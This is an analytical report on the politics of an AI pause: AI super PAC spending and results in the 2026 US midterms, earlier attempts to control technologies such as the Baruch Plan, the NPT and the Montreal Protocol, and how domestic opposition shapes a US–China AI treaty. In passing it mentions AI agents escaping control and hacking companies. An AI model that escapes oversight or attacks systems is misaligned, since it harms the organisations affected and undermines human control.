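Greg Casar, who sponsored the superintelligence ban with Sanders, is more hopeful, calling the revolt "the early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake". Some people who came to a meeting about water may well have stayed to hear about job losses and escaped AI agents. A pollster could test this by asking opponents of a local data centre whether they would accept it if their bills did not rise. Those who still said no would be the most likely recruits to a pause campaign.

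Restrictions on data centres could still slow AI as a side effect. Nexus Hubbard, one of the Texas sites under construction, is meant to supply 6,400 megawatts, mostly to Anthropic. If Texas stopped it, Anthropic would have to train and run its models with less computing power than planned. But rivals with sites elsewhere would gain an advantage, so a state moratorium would slow whichever companies were building there.

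### Two networks of political money

AI companies and investors spent heavily on the same elections, mostly through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with a candidate. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. That is more than 130 times what PauseAI has spent since 2023.

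The larger network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025. It wants light regulation and a single national standard that would override state laws. Andreessen and Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir with Thiel, also backs it, and the network had raised $125 million in all, according to GZERO Media.

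Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave it $1 million and that Anthropic has given millions to an associated nonprofit, on condition that the money does not go to elections. Each network has one committee for Democrats and another for Republicans, because both want allies in whichever party wins.

The midterm spending contest was partly between people at OpenAI and people at Anthropic, and neither network was campaigning for a pause. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) says the industry's spending aimed to block state AI rules and punish legislators who propose them. By late June, groups that wanted more regulation had outspent their opponents, nearly $28 million to $22 million, according to a count quoted by Fortune (2026).

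### The main races

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | Public First: about $15 million for Alex Bores. Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against him | Bores came second |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future's side: $4.8 million for Darline Graham, Republican | Lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Florida's 25th District, House | Leading the Future: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz, Democrat. Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer, Republican | Moskowitz won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
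| Montana's 1st District, House | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint, Republican | Lost, 45.7% to 51.5% |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $274,000 for Pete Ricketts, Republican | Won, 50.3% to 43.7% |

The two networks spent more than a quarter of their money on one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member who co-wrote the RAISE Act. The act requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Leading the Future opposed him to warn other legislators against writing such laws. In June, Bores lost the primary to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

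Both sides had reason to be disappointed. Public First spent about $15 million and failed to elect Bores, the country's best-known AI regulator. Leading the Future kept him out of Congress, but the winner also supports regulation. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode argued in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that the attacks had caused a backlash and brought Bores within a few thousand votes of winning. But Calvin supports AI regulation, and nobody knows how Bores would have done if neither network had spent money on the race. In Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia won his state senate race after months of defying the White House over an AI transparency bill.

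Leading the Future was much more cautious after June. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The biggest exception was South Carolina, where Democrat Annie Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and won. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The network still has just over $20 million.

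### What the results can show

A super PAC can look successful by supporting candidates who were going to win anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows how this worked for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that Leading the Future copied. Fairshake backed the winner in all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite, but in only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Its overall win rate of 91 percent is therefore little evidence of what its money achieved.

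*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reported the morning after the election that crypto and AI groups had together spent about $250 million and that their side had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. Roughly two-thirds of the money came from crypto, including $64 million spent in a failed attempt to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio out of the Senate, so these totals are weak evidence about AI in particular.

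It was also a very good year for Democrats. Most Republicans in close races lost, whether their AI money came from Leading the Future or from Public First. Trump was unpopular, and Ruddock points out that voters were angry about grocery prices, corruption and immigration raids. In Florida, Singer had more than three times as much AI money behind him as Moskowitz and still lost, but Moskowitz was a Democratic incumbent.

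The South Carolina result is consistent with the $4.8 million in advertising having helped Graham or hurt her. If the advertising improved her margin by two points, she would have lost by 6.4 points without it instead of 4.4. If the "Data Center Darline" nickname cost her five points, she would have won without the money. To tell which happened, a researcher would need to compare similar districts where the super PACs spent different amounts for reasons unrelated to the candidates' chances, but super PACs do not choose races that way.

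The elections showed legislators that the industry's money cannot reliably protect the candidates it backs, and that accepting it can become an embarrassment. A member of Congress who was afraid of being the next Bores has less reason to be afraid than in June. But no candidate in these races lost for refusing to support a pause on AI training, so members have also learned that they can still safely ignore the 67 percent.

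Democrats won control of Congress in the 2026 midterms (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). From January they will choose the committee chairs and schedule the votes, so an AI bill will no longer depend on Ted Cruz and John Thune to reach the Senate floor. The filibuster and Trump's veto remain obstacles, but Congress can investigate without his signature. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts has said technology executives will need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas".

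## What happened to earlier attempts to ban or control a technology?

Only one of four earlier attempts to stop or limit a technology led to a binding worldwide ban. The 1987 Montreal Protocol got rid of the main chemicals destroying the ozone layer, after the largest manufacturer decided that a ban could be good for business. The 1946 Baruch Plan for atomic energy failed because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would make itself vulnerable first. The UN could not agree on a treaty against human cloning, although almost every government wanted to outlaw cloning to produce babies. European campaigners kept genetically modified crops out of most of Europe's fields, but farmers elsewhere went on planting them.

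Scher and colleagues, who cite a precedent for each article of their draft AI treaty, point out that precedent shows a measure is possible, not that it will work. These technologies also differ from AI in important ways:

| | Who would have to stop | Visibility | Commercial value | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic weapons, 1946 | Two governments, and soon others | Large plants, but secret ones | Unclear | None |
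| Ozone-destroying chemicals, 1987 | A few large producers | Factories that reported their output | About $1 billion a year | Known, but expensive |
| Human cloning, 2001–2005 | Any well-equipped laboratory | Very low | Small | None yet for research |
| Modified crops, from 1996 | A few seed companies and millions of farmers | Open fields | Billions of dollars a year | Ordinary seeds |
| Frontier AI, 2026 | A few companies, mostly American and Chinese | Large data centres, but not what they train | Hundreds of billions of dollars in yearly investment | Specialised AI, for some uses |

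### The Baruch Plan: who disarms first?

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up in stages under a plan for international control. Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission, presented the plan. He had adapted it from a report by a group that included Robert Oppenheimer. An international authority would own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb, and would license and inspect other atomic activities.

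Baruch insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. He also wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources, before the Americans had revealed anything comparable. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) calls this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could have learned what it wanted and then abandoned the process. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, made the same objection at the time. He said the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

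Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, and the veto would stay. That would have disarmed the United States before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building.

Baruch made the veto his main issue, but it probably mattered least, because if a country broke the treaty, the others could go to war without the Security Council's permission. Inspection was a much harder problem. Inspectors with enough access to reassure Washington would also have learned a great deal about Soviet military weaknesses, and Stalin did not want foreign missions in his country.

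The Soviet position shifted on paper in November 1946, when Stalin agreed to propose permanent international inspection bodies, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. But he had started a crash programme to build an atomic bomb in August 1945 and never slowed it. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* quotes a Soviet diplomat who privately told Baruch's aide that his government wanted to act "without any interference or control from the outside".

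Many American officials didn't want a deal to control atomic weapons either. They thought the bomb protected Europe from the much larger Soviet army, and they expected to keep their monopoly for years. People in Washington joked that the Russians couldn't deliver an atomic bomb in a suitcase because they didn't know how to make a suitcase. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the United States responded by developing the hydrogen bomb.

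The UN Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, the New York Herald Tribune reported in an article excerpted in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The vote had no practical effect because the Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council. By 1959 the United States and the Soviet Union together had more than 10,000 warheads.

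ControlAI blames the Baruch Plan's failure on countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty in *Cold War to Code War*. That is part of the explanation, but Zaidi and Dafoe think several other causes would each have been enough to defeat the plan. A fairer plan might have failed too. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb".

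The atomic case most resembles AI in the rivalry between two powers, one of them ahead and each afraid that the other will cheat. MIRI's draft treaty gives both powers a veto, which avoids the earlier dispute over vetoes but weakens enforcement. But in 1946 governments owned the whole atomic industry and could have closed it without ruining investors. Nuclear tests are also easier to detect than training runs. And a country that can already retaliate after a nuclear attack gains little from more bombs, whereas nobody knows of a point at which better AI stops being an advantage.

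Baruch's contemporaries had also seen Hiroshima and Nagasaki destroyed. Zaidi and Dafoe think the bombings and the war that had just ended are why officials took such a radical proposal seriously. AI agents have hacked companies, but nothing they have done compares with the destruction of a city. On the other hand, today's great powers know far more about each other than Truman and Stalin did.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

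The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a nuclear treaty in 1968, but it mainly limited other countries. China's first nuclear test, in 1964, had surprised both and given them a shared reason to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. The text, published by the UN's disarmament office as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, separates countries that had tested a weapon before 1967 from those that had not.

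Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promised never to build or accept any, and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. In return they kept the right to nuclear power and could expect help with equipment and information. The treaty also gave them cheap access to "peaceful" nuclear explosions, which engineers then hoped to use for digging canals. The five states with nuclear weapons promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the treaty set no deadline.

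In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries would have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* still treats nonproliferation as a failure, because four countries have joined the original five, and uses it to argue against an AI treaty. It credits American military protection for the restraint other countries have shown. That probably explains much of the restraint in Japan and South Korea. But of the four newer nuclear powers, India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal three years before its first test.

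The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports in *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* that no country has built a bomb while under the treaty's inspections, though Iraq may have been less than a year from its first test in 1991. The International Atomic Energy Agency then tightened its rules and began looking for undeclared sites as well as checking declared ones. It still largely missed a Syrian site that Israel bombed in 2007.

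Sceptics reply that countries sign because they do not want a bomb anyway. This is very hard to test, since a government that does want one has strong reason to hide it. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* discusses 13 statistical studies, of which six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant link. The most careful study, by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, compared members with similar non-members. It estimated the yearly chance of pursuing a bomb at 1.14 percent for members and 6.65 percent for non-members, or about 11 and 50 percent over ten years. Even if hidden intentions explain some of that gap, the treaty has probably helped.

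The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has done less for disarmament than for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. In May 2026 its third review conference in a row ended without agreement, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). A dispute over Iran prevented a deal, and much of the disarmament language had already been cut from earlier drafts. A government invited to join an AI treaty led by the United States and China could reasonably ask whether the two would keep their promises to other countries any better this time.

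The bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty resembles MIRI's proposal, under which most countries would accept inspections and keep the peaceful use of existing models. But the five nuclear powers could keep improving their weapons, whereas a pause would also stop the leading AI developers. The treaty is therefore a better precedent for restricting AI to a few countries than for halting it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists two common objections to an AI version of the IAEA: the agency has struggled to enforce its own rules, and AI may develop faster than any institution can respond.

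The treaty was also meant to be reviewed after 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined this and other arms-control and environmental treaties and found none that set conditions for ending the whole treaty. A pause that ended once AI was demonstrably safe would need such a condition.

### Why DuPont changed sides

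In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The American company DuPont, which had nearly a quarter of the world's CFC production capacity, spent the next decade arguing that the science was too uncertain to justify more rules, and helped organise an industry lobby against them.

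DuPont had already seen American producers lose an estimated 20 percent of the world market because the United States banned most CFC spray cans in the late 1970s and European governments did not. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues that DuPont's later support for a treaty was largely a business decision. By the mid-1980s the company's main CFCs earned little profit. It had known of possible substitutes for years but had stopped working on them, because they would cost far more and nobody would buy them while CFCs were legal.

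In 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. American regulators began discussing an 85 percent cut in CFC production, and DuPont expected strict national rules. A treaty would also bind its European competitors and create a market for CFC substitutes. In September 1986, DuPont supported a UN agreement to limit CFC emissions and said it could supply substitutes in volume within about five years if it had the right incentives.

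The company expected CFC substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much as CFCs. Buyers put up little resistance because CFCs were such a small part of the cost of their products. If a $600 refrigerator contained $2 worth of CFCs, a substitute at ten times the price would add $18, or 3 percent.

DuPont's support for controls was still limited. It would have preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years, and Greenpeace's hostile history of the company, *Du Pont*, quotes it telling Congress in 1987 that there was no crisis "that demands unilateral regulation". The Montreal Protocol, signed that September, required only a 50 percent cut. In March 1988 a scientific panel found ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and within a week DuPont announced it would stop making CFCs. Its managers said they had not discussed money that week, but Maxwell and Briscoe counter that the company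 had been moving towards substitutes for two years.

The Montreal Protocol barred its members from trading CFCs with non-members, so a company gained little by moving its factory to a country that had not signed, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. The treaty gave poorer countries with low CFC consumption ten extra years to comply.

China and India still refused to join the Montreal Protocol because industrialised countries used more than 80 percent of all CFCs, and the two governments saw no reason to pay for a problem they had barely caused. In 1990 the protocol's members agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000 and set up a fund to help poorer countries switch. China joined the next year and India the year after. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, attributes the protocol's success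 to this fund and to the rules for sharing technology. However, the chemical companies avoided compulsory licensing of their substitutes.

AI also has few important producers, and its chip supply chain is even more concentrated. MIRI's plan to deny chips to countries outside the treaty would work much like the trade rules. A fund could pay for poorer countries' access to existing models. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) suggests similar arrangements, but warns that AI moves faster, involves more kinds of actors and creates stronger competitive pressure.

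General-purpose AI, however, is harder to replace than CFCs were. DuPont could sell a different gas for the same refrigerator, while a company that gave up general-purpose AI for specialised tools could no longer do most of what its customers want. CFCs were also a business of only about $1 billion a year, a tiny fraction of what AI companies now spend on data centres. And while DuPont expected to earn more from a ban, no AI company stands to earn more from a pause, except perhaps a leader that kept its lead.

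DuPont supported a treaty partly because it expected worse from American regulation. An AI company that expects only a voluntary accord from the US government has much less reason to ask for a treaty.

### The UN's attempt to ban human cloning

In 2001, France and Germany asked the UN to write a treaty against cloning babies. Hardly any government objected, but governments disagreed about research cloning, in which scientists create a cloned embryo and destroy it to obtain stem cells, in the hope of treating diseases.

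Costa Rica and the United States led a group that wanted to ban cloning both for making babies and for research. Belgium led another group, including Britain and China, that wanted to ban cloned babies but let each country decide about research. Many scientists and patients' groups supported Belgium's version. The first group objected that research cloning killed human embryos, and that a treaty that banned only cloned babies would seem to approve of it. Britain had just legalised research cloning and would not agree to ban it. So each side preferred no treaty to the other side's version.

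Four years of talks did not change this. In November 2003 the UN's legal committee voted 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions, to postpone the question. A year later the governments gave up on a treaty and settled for a declaration. The General Assembly adopted it on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions, so fewer than half of the UN's 191 members voted for it.

The UN Declaration on Human Cloning calls on countries to prohibit all human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. A government that saw no conflict between cloning for research and human dignity could read this as permitting such research. The declaration was also not binding, and Britain said it would continue to license the research.

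Today's pause supporters could fail in the same way, since they too agree on the worst outcome but disagree about how much else to forbid. Cloning and AI have little else in common. Someone could attempt cloning in a few rooms that inspectors would struggle to find, while frontier AI training needs an enormous building. But very few people wanted to clone a baby. The method was dangerous and inefficient (Dolly the sheep was the only success from 277 attempts), and there was little money in it. Dozens of countries banned it on their own, and nobody is known to have done it. National laws can be enough when hardly anyone wants to break them, which is not the case with AI.

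In 2006 and 2007, too late to help the negotiators, Japanese researchers found a way to turn ordinary cells, first from mice and then from humans, into cells very similar to embryonic stem cells. This removed much of the need for research cloning, so opponents of a total ban would have had less to lose from one.

### Europe's resistance to modified crops

The first American shipments of genetically modified soybeans reached Europe in late 1996, a few months after the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably infected people. The crops had nothing to do with the disease, but many Europeans no longer believed officials who said food was safe. A 1999 scandal over contaminated Belgian chicken feed increased their distrust.

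Seed companies such as Monsanto, the American government and many scientists opposed restrictions on genetically modified crops. Environmental groups had far less money, so they pressured supermarkets, which could switch to ordinary soya at little cost. By the end of 1999 the big British chains were removing modified ingredients from their own brands. In June 1999 France, Italy, Denmark, Greece and Luxembourg said they would block new approvals, and the EU granted none until 2004.

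In 2006 the United States, Canada and Argentina won a World Trade Organization case against the EU over genetically modified crops, but the ruling hardly changed what European farmers planted. The biotechnology companies gave up on the European market, though they never came round to their critics' view. BASF moved its crop biotechnology headquarters to the United States in 2012, and Monsanto withdrew most of its applications to grow new crops in Europe in 2013. Since 2015 EU countries have been able to ban cultivation on their own territory, and more than half have done so.

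No global ban on genetically modified crops followed. The Cartagena Protocol, an international agreement from 2000, lets a country refuse imports of living modified organisms but does not stop anyone from developing them, and the United States never joined. Farmers now grow modified crops on roughly 200 million hectares, about the area of Mexico. Europe itself imports large amounts of modified soya for animal feed.

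The case supports PauseAI's hope that a movement with little money can beat a rich industry if it is ready when the public loses trust. A shock unrelated to the technology can cause that loss of trust. The case also supports the techno-optimists' complaint about excessive caution, because major scientific reviews have not found approved genetically modified foods to be more dangerous to eat than ordinary ones.

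European shoppers gave up very little by avoiding genetically modified food, however. The early crops mainly helped farmers control weeds and insects, and ordinary food was on the same shelf at about the same price. People who use a chatbot every day, by contrast, would notice if it stopped improving. An employer or a hospital could refuse to buy a new AI model, as the supermarkets refused modified soya, but it would have to believe that competitors who bought the model would not benefit.

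Europe was also able to restrict modified crops without other regions doing the same. A country can keep most modified maize out of its fields whatever farmers in Iowa plant, but a country that bans frontier training would still be exposed to a superintelligence built in California or Beijing.

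## How does opposition block or reshape an agreement?

A government that wants to limit AI has to make two deals, one with foreign governments and one with the people at home who could stop it. Opponents can block either deal, and negotiators who expect trouble at home may ask for less from the start. Opponents can vote down a treaty together even if they reject it for opposite reasons.

### Putnam's two-level game

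In *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam compared a national leader to someone playing a game at two tables. Foreign leaders sit at one table, and party leaders, ministries and interest groups from the leader's own country sit at the other. Putnam calls the agreements that could win approval at home a "win-set", and two countries can reach a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

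Domestic approval of a treaty can depend on institutions that don't vote on it. In 1930, the Japanese military had a special say over a naval treaty. China's legislature rarely defies its leaders, but the army or a ministry that promotes AI could still delay or weaken a treaty.

In this hypothetical example, the stringency of an AI agreement is measured from 0, no limits on AI, to 10, no frontier training anywhere. Washington could get anything from 1 to 4 approved at home, and Beijing anything from 2 to 5. The pause movement would support only 6 to 10. The two governments could agree on any level from 2 to 4. The movement would be disappointed but could not prevent the deal, because it has no seat at the talks. But if the president needed the votes of the movement's allies in Congress, no deal would be possible, because Washington's range ends at 4 and the movement's starts at 6.

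A small win-set can help a negotiator. If Congress would accept nothing above 3 and China nothing below 2, American diplomats could honestly tell China that 4 was impossible, and the deal would fall between 2 and 3. During the Panama Canal talks in the 1970s, the US secretary of state warned the Panamanians several times that 67 senators would have to accept the result. But if Congress would accept nothing above 1.5, the two countries' ranges would no longer overlap and the talks would fail.

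Putnam also observed that people who lose little when talks fail are the hardest to satisfy. Trump fits this description because he expects no disaster from unrestrained AI. He can reject almost any offer, whereas a president who feared a catastrophe next year would accept worse terms.

Divisions at home sometimes make a deal easier. At a 1978 summit in Bonn, West Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies, and the United States promised to let domestic oil prices rise. Putnam found that in each country a powerful minority already wanted what the other countries were demanding but could not get it through alone. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, "let himself be pushed" into a policy he privately favoured. An AI agreement could come about the same way if American and Chinese officials who want limits could each point to an offer from the other side. The staff who signed *Pacing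 the Frontier* are one such minority in the United States. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a comparable group has any influence in Beijing.

### Thirty-four senators

The US Constitution makes Washington's win-set unusually small. A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators present and voting. If all 100 vote, it needs 67, so 34 can block it. In principle, those 34 could come from the 17 least populous states, which have about 7 percent of the population.

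In a hypothetical Senate, 66 members support a treaty with China. Of the other 34, fifteen distrust China, nine represent states with chip factories, six fear world government and four think the treaty is too weak. The president needs only one of them to reach two-thirds. But making the treaty stricter to win over the four who think it is too weak might lose some of the 66, and so might weakening it to win over the nine from states with chip factories.

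Something like this happened to the Treaty of Versailles, which some Americans thought too harsh on Germany and others too lenient. In the Senate's final vote, in March 1920, 12 senators who rejected the League of Nations outright and 23 Democrats loyal to President Wilson voted against the treaty. The Democrats wanted the League but not the conditions that Republicans had attached. The treaty got 49 votes to 35, seven short of the two-thirds it needed.

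Opponents can also stop a treaty in committee. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) explains that the Foreign Relations Committee can decline to act on one. Unlike a bill, a treaty doesn't lapse at the end of a Congress, so it can wait for decades. President Truman submitted the Genocide Convention in 1949, and the Senate approved it in 1986.

Senators can also rewrite a treaty, since amendments and reservations need only a simple majority. If 51 senators exempted military data centres from inspection, China would have to accept the change or reopen the talks. The Senate might then easily approve a treaty that China rejects.

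### Executive agreements and the next president

Presidents can avoid the two-thirds rule by making an executive agreement instead of a treaty. A congressional-executive agreement, such as the North American Free Trade Agreement, needs a simple majority in each house. A Senate filibuster could still block one unless Congress had agreed in advance to hold an up-or-down vote, as it has for many trade deals. A sole executive agreement needs no vote in Congress.

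However, a president's signature alone would not stop American companies from training models. The government has some powers over them. In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, according to Amir's article for the Australian Institute of International Affairs. But a general halt lasting years would probably require Congress to pass a law.

A sole executive agreement has a bigger weakness, which is that the next president can cancel it. Ballotpedia's *Learning Journey* notes that one president negotiated the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran and another nullified it. Obama joined the Paris climate agreement, Trump left it, Biden rejoined and Trump left again.

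Treaties seem to last longer than executive agreements. Nyarko, in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, compared all 7,966 American treaties and executive agreements in an official list between 1982 and 2012, and found that treaties stayed in force significantly longer, even after allowing for other differences. He concludes that a president who goes through the Senate shows a stronger commitment. In a response, Koremenos (2019) describes time on the list as Nyarko's proxy for durability. This proxy can mislead because an agreement may leave the list after doing its job. Presidents may also send the Senate mostly agreements that both parties already like.

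The Senate unanimously approved the UN climate convention in 1992, but that did not stop the Trump administration from announcing in January 2026 that the United States would leave it, which no country had ever done. Most legal scholars think a president can do this alone, according to *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?* (Nevitt and Patel, 2026). Congress has barred presidents from withdrawing the United States from NATO on their own, apparently the first law of its kind, but *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (Sokol, 2026) found no court precedent that would settle whether the law is valid. Congress could write a similar clause into a law on AI, but its validity would be just as uncertain.

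If each presidential election had a 25 percent chance of leading to withdrawal, an agreement would have about a 42 percent chance of surviving three elections. Inspectors catch governments that cheat, but they cannot reduce this risk. Putnam calls it "involuntary defection" when a government means to keep its promise but can't deliver, and China would have to worry about that as well as cheating.

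Partly for these reasons, governments increasingly sign nonbinding agreements. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2022) argues that these now overshadow both treaties and executive agreements. The Trump–Xi meetings produced examples. Before the September summit, the Center for American Progress urged the two governments to start buying time for AI control, but *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reported no major breakthroughs. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither government had explained how November's promise on military AI would work. Such promises meet little resistance at home because they require so little.

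### Centralisation as a second scale

Stringency alone can't explain why someone who dislikes AI would oppose a treaty against it. A second scale, centralisation, measures how much enforcement power the rules give to one authority. At 0, every country polices itself. At 10, a single world body inspects and punishes everyone. The scores below are invented, and real members of each group would differ a good deal:

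| Group | Most stringency it would accept | Most centralisation it would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Techno-optimists | 2 | 3 |
| Open-source developers | 3 | 3 |
| AI ethics researchers | 8 | 5 |
| Degrowth advocates | 9 | 3 |
| Nationalist conservatives who want limits on AI | 8 | 2 |
| Campaigners who fear extinction | 10 | 9 |

A strict global pause might score 8 for stringency and 7 for centralisation, because tighter limits require inspectors to find smaller clusters. Techno-optimists and open-source developers would reject it as too strict. Degrowth advocates, ethics researchers and nationalists could accept the strictness but would reject the inspectorate. Only the last group in the table would accept both.

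A US-only pause enforced by American officials might score 8 and 2, and four of the six groups could accept it. This may be why a broad American coalition unites more easily behind a domestic moratorium than behind a treaty. Leicht fears this outcome.

The scores also suggest that the ethics researchers could accept a strict pause if better remote monitoring cut the centralisation it needs from 7 to 5. The degrowth advocates and the nationalists still could not accept it.

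### Are these groups large enough to matter?

The degrowth movement has no bloc in Congress and has barely discussed an AI treaty, so it matters little to a vote count in Washington. It has more supporters in Europe, but the European Union has no veto over a deal between the United States and China. The claim that degrowth advocates and techno-optimists could jointly block a pause is therefore true on the two scales, but it is misleading because it overstates the degrowth movement's political power.

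Techno-optimists are also few, but they have money and access. Sacks, Zuckerberg and Musk helped stop an executive order in May. Among the critics of concentrated power, open-source developers and ethics researchers have little influence on elections, but many Republican senators distrust global institutions, and a treaty would need some of their votes.

A small group matters most when a vote is close. In December 2012 the US Senate voted 61 to 38 for the UN convention on disability rights, five votes short of two-thirds. The convention largely followed existing American law, but home-schooling parents, a tiny part of the electorate, had campaigned against it because they feared the UN would interfere with their children's education.

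A small group can also supply arguments for a larger one to use. A senator who wants to protect a chip factory probably won't give that reason in a speech about human extinction. He might instead quote Thiel on tyranny or Kagame on Africa being left behind.

### Five versions and what each concession costs

Negotiators can try to win opponents over by changing the agreement, but most changes drive someone else away:

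| Version | Who opposes it | A concession that might win them | Whom it would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary audits | PauseAI, and ethics researchers who want enforceable law | Make the audits compulsory and publish the results | Sacks, Huang and Zuckerberg |
| Pacing among democracies | The White House, Nvidia and Beijing | Drop the demand for tighter chip export controls | Amodei and China hawks in Congress |
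| A conditional pause with agreed triggers | Companies close to a trigger | Set the triggers higher | PauseAI |
| A verified US–China pause | The White House, techno-optimists, and Beijing if it has to stay behind | Let Chinese companies catch up first | Senators who want to keep the American lead |
| A worldwide ban | All of the above, plus India, the Gulf states and critics of concentrated power | Give more countries a vote and add an expiry date | Campaigners who fear extinction, and both governments that would lose a veto |

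Voluntary audits face the least opposition because companies can ignore the results. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that companies' own reports do not replace outside oversight. Some modest additions might lose little support. For example, the Institute for Progress wants Congress to require companies to be open about how they manage the risks of automated AI research, and to give the federal centre for AI standards at least $84 million a year.

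**Pacing among democracies** does not require China's consent. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June Amodei was already calling for democracies to coordinate. Dropping the export controls would please Nvidia and make Beijing less hostile, but it would not satisfy the White House, which objects to the coordination itself. It would also shrink the lead that is supposed to make pacing safe.

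Amir considers a **conditional pause** the thoughtful version of the proposal. Governments would agree on risk thresholds in advance, and a slowdown would apply only to the most capable systems once they crossed one. Its political advantage is that people who disagree about AI can all sign it, since someone who thinks dangerous AI is 30 years away expects the trigger never to matter. The trouble comes when a company is about to reach the threshold and billions of dollars depend on how an official interprets a test. If the governments also had to agree that the trigger had been reached, any of them could delay the pause when it was needed.

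**A verified US–China pause** has some support inside the industry. International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026) reports that Amodei thinks the United States should pause only if China does too. He put the chances of that at "very low" but added that "we should try". His condition is reasonable for a company worried about Chinese competition, but if officials in Beijing set the same condition for Washington, each side will wait for the other.

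**A worldwide ban** needs the most signatures. Leicht argues that a single country's refusal could defeat it, since that country would become the obvious place to build data centres. He adds that American influence over other countries is shrinking. Scher and colleagues would deny such a country chips and, as a last resort, use force. That might work against a small state with no chip industry, but it would confirm what critics say about centralised power.

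Some concessions don't change the limits, so they lose fewer supporters. Putnam points out that a payment should go to whoever can tip the vote, even if the payment is worth little to the country as a whole. President Carter offered wavering senators public works projects, among other things, to win approval of the Panama Canal treaties. The Senate approved each treaty with 68 votes, one more than necessary. In the example of the 34 senators, a retraining fund for chip workers in one state might win the missing vote and lose fewer supporters than any change to the treaty would.

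### Bootleggers and Baptists

An opponent who expects to profit from the rules does not need concessions. The economist Bruce Yandle wrote in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) that, while working for the US government, he noticed that companies did not always oppose costly regulations and that some feared losing them. He compared this to laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they shut down the competition.

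Sixteen years later, Yandle argued in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* that lasting social regulation needs both groups. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to act, and the bootleggers pay for the politics. In one of his examples, the timber company Weyerhaeuser restricted logging on 320,000 acres to protect the northern spotted owl, while the government closed more than five million acres of federal forest to loggers. The price of lumber soared, and Weyerhaeuser's quarterly profit rose 81 percent to $86.6 million.

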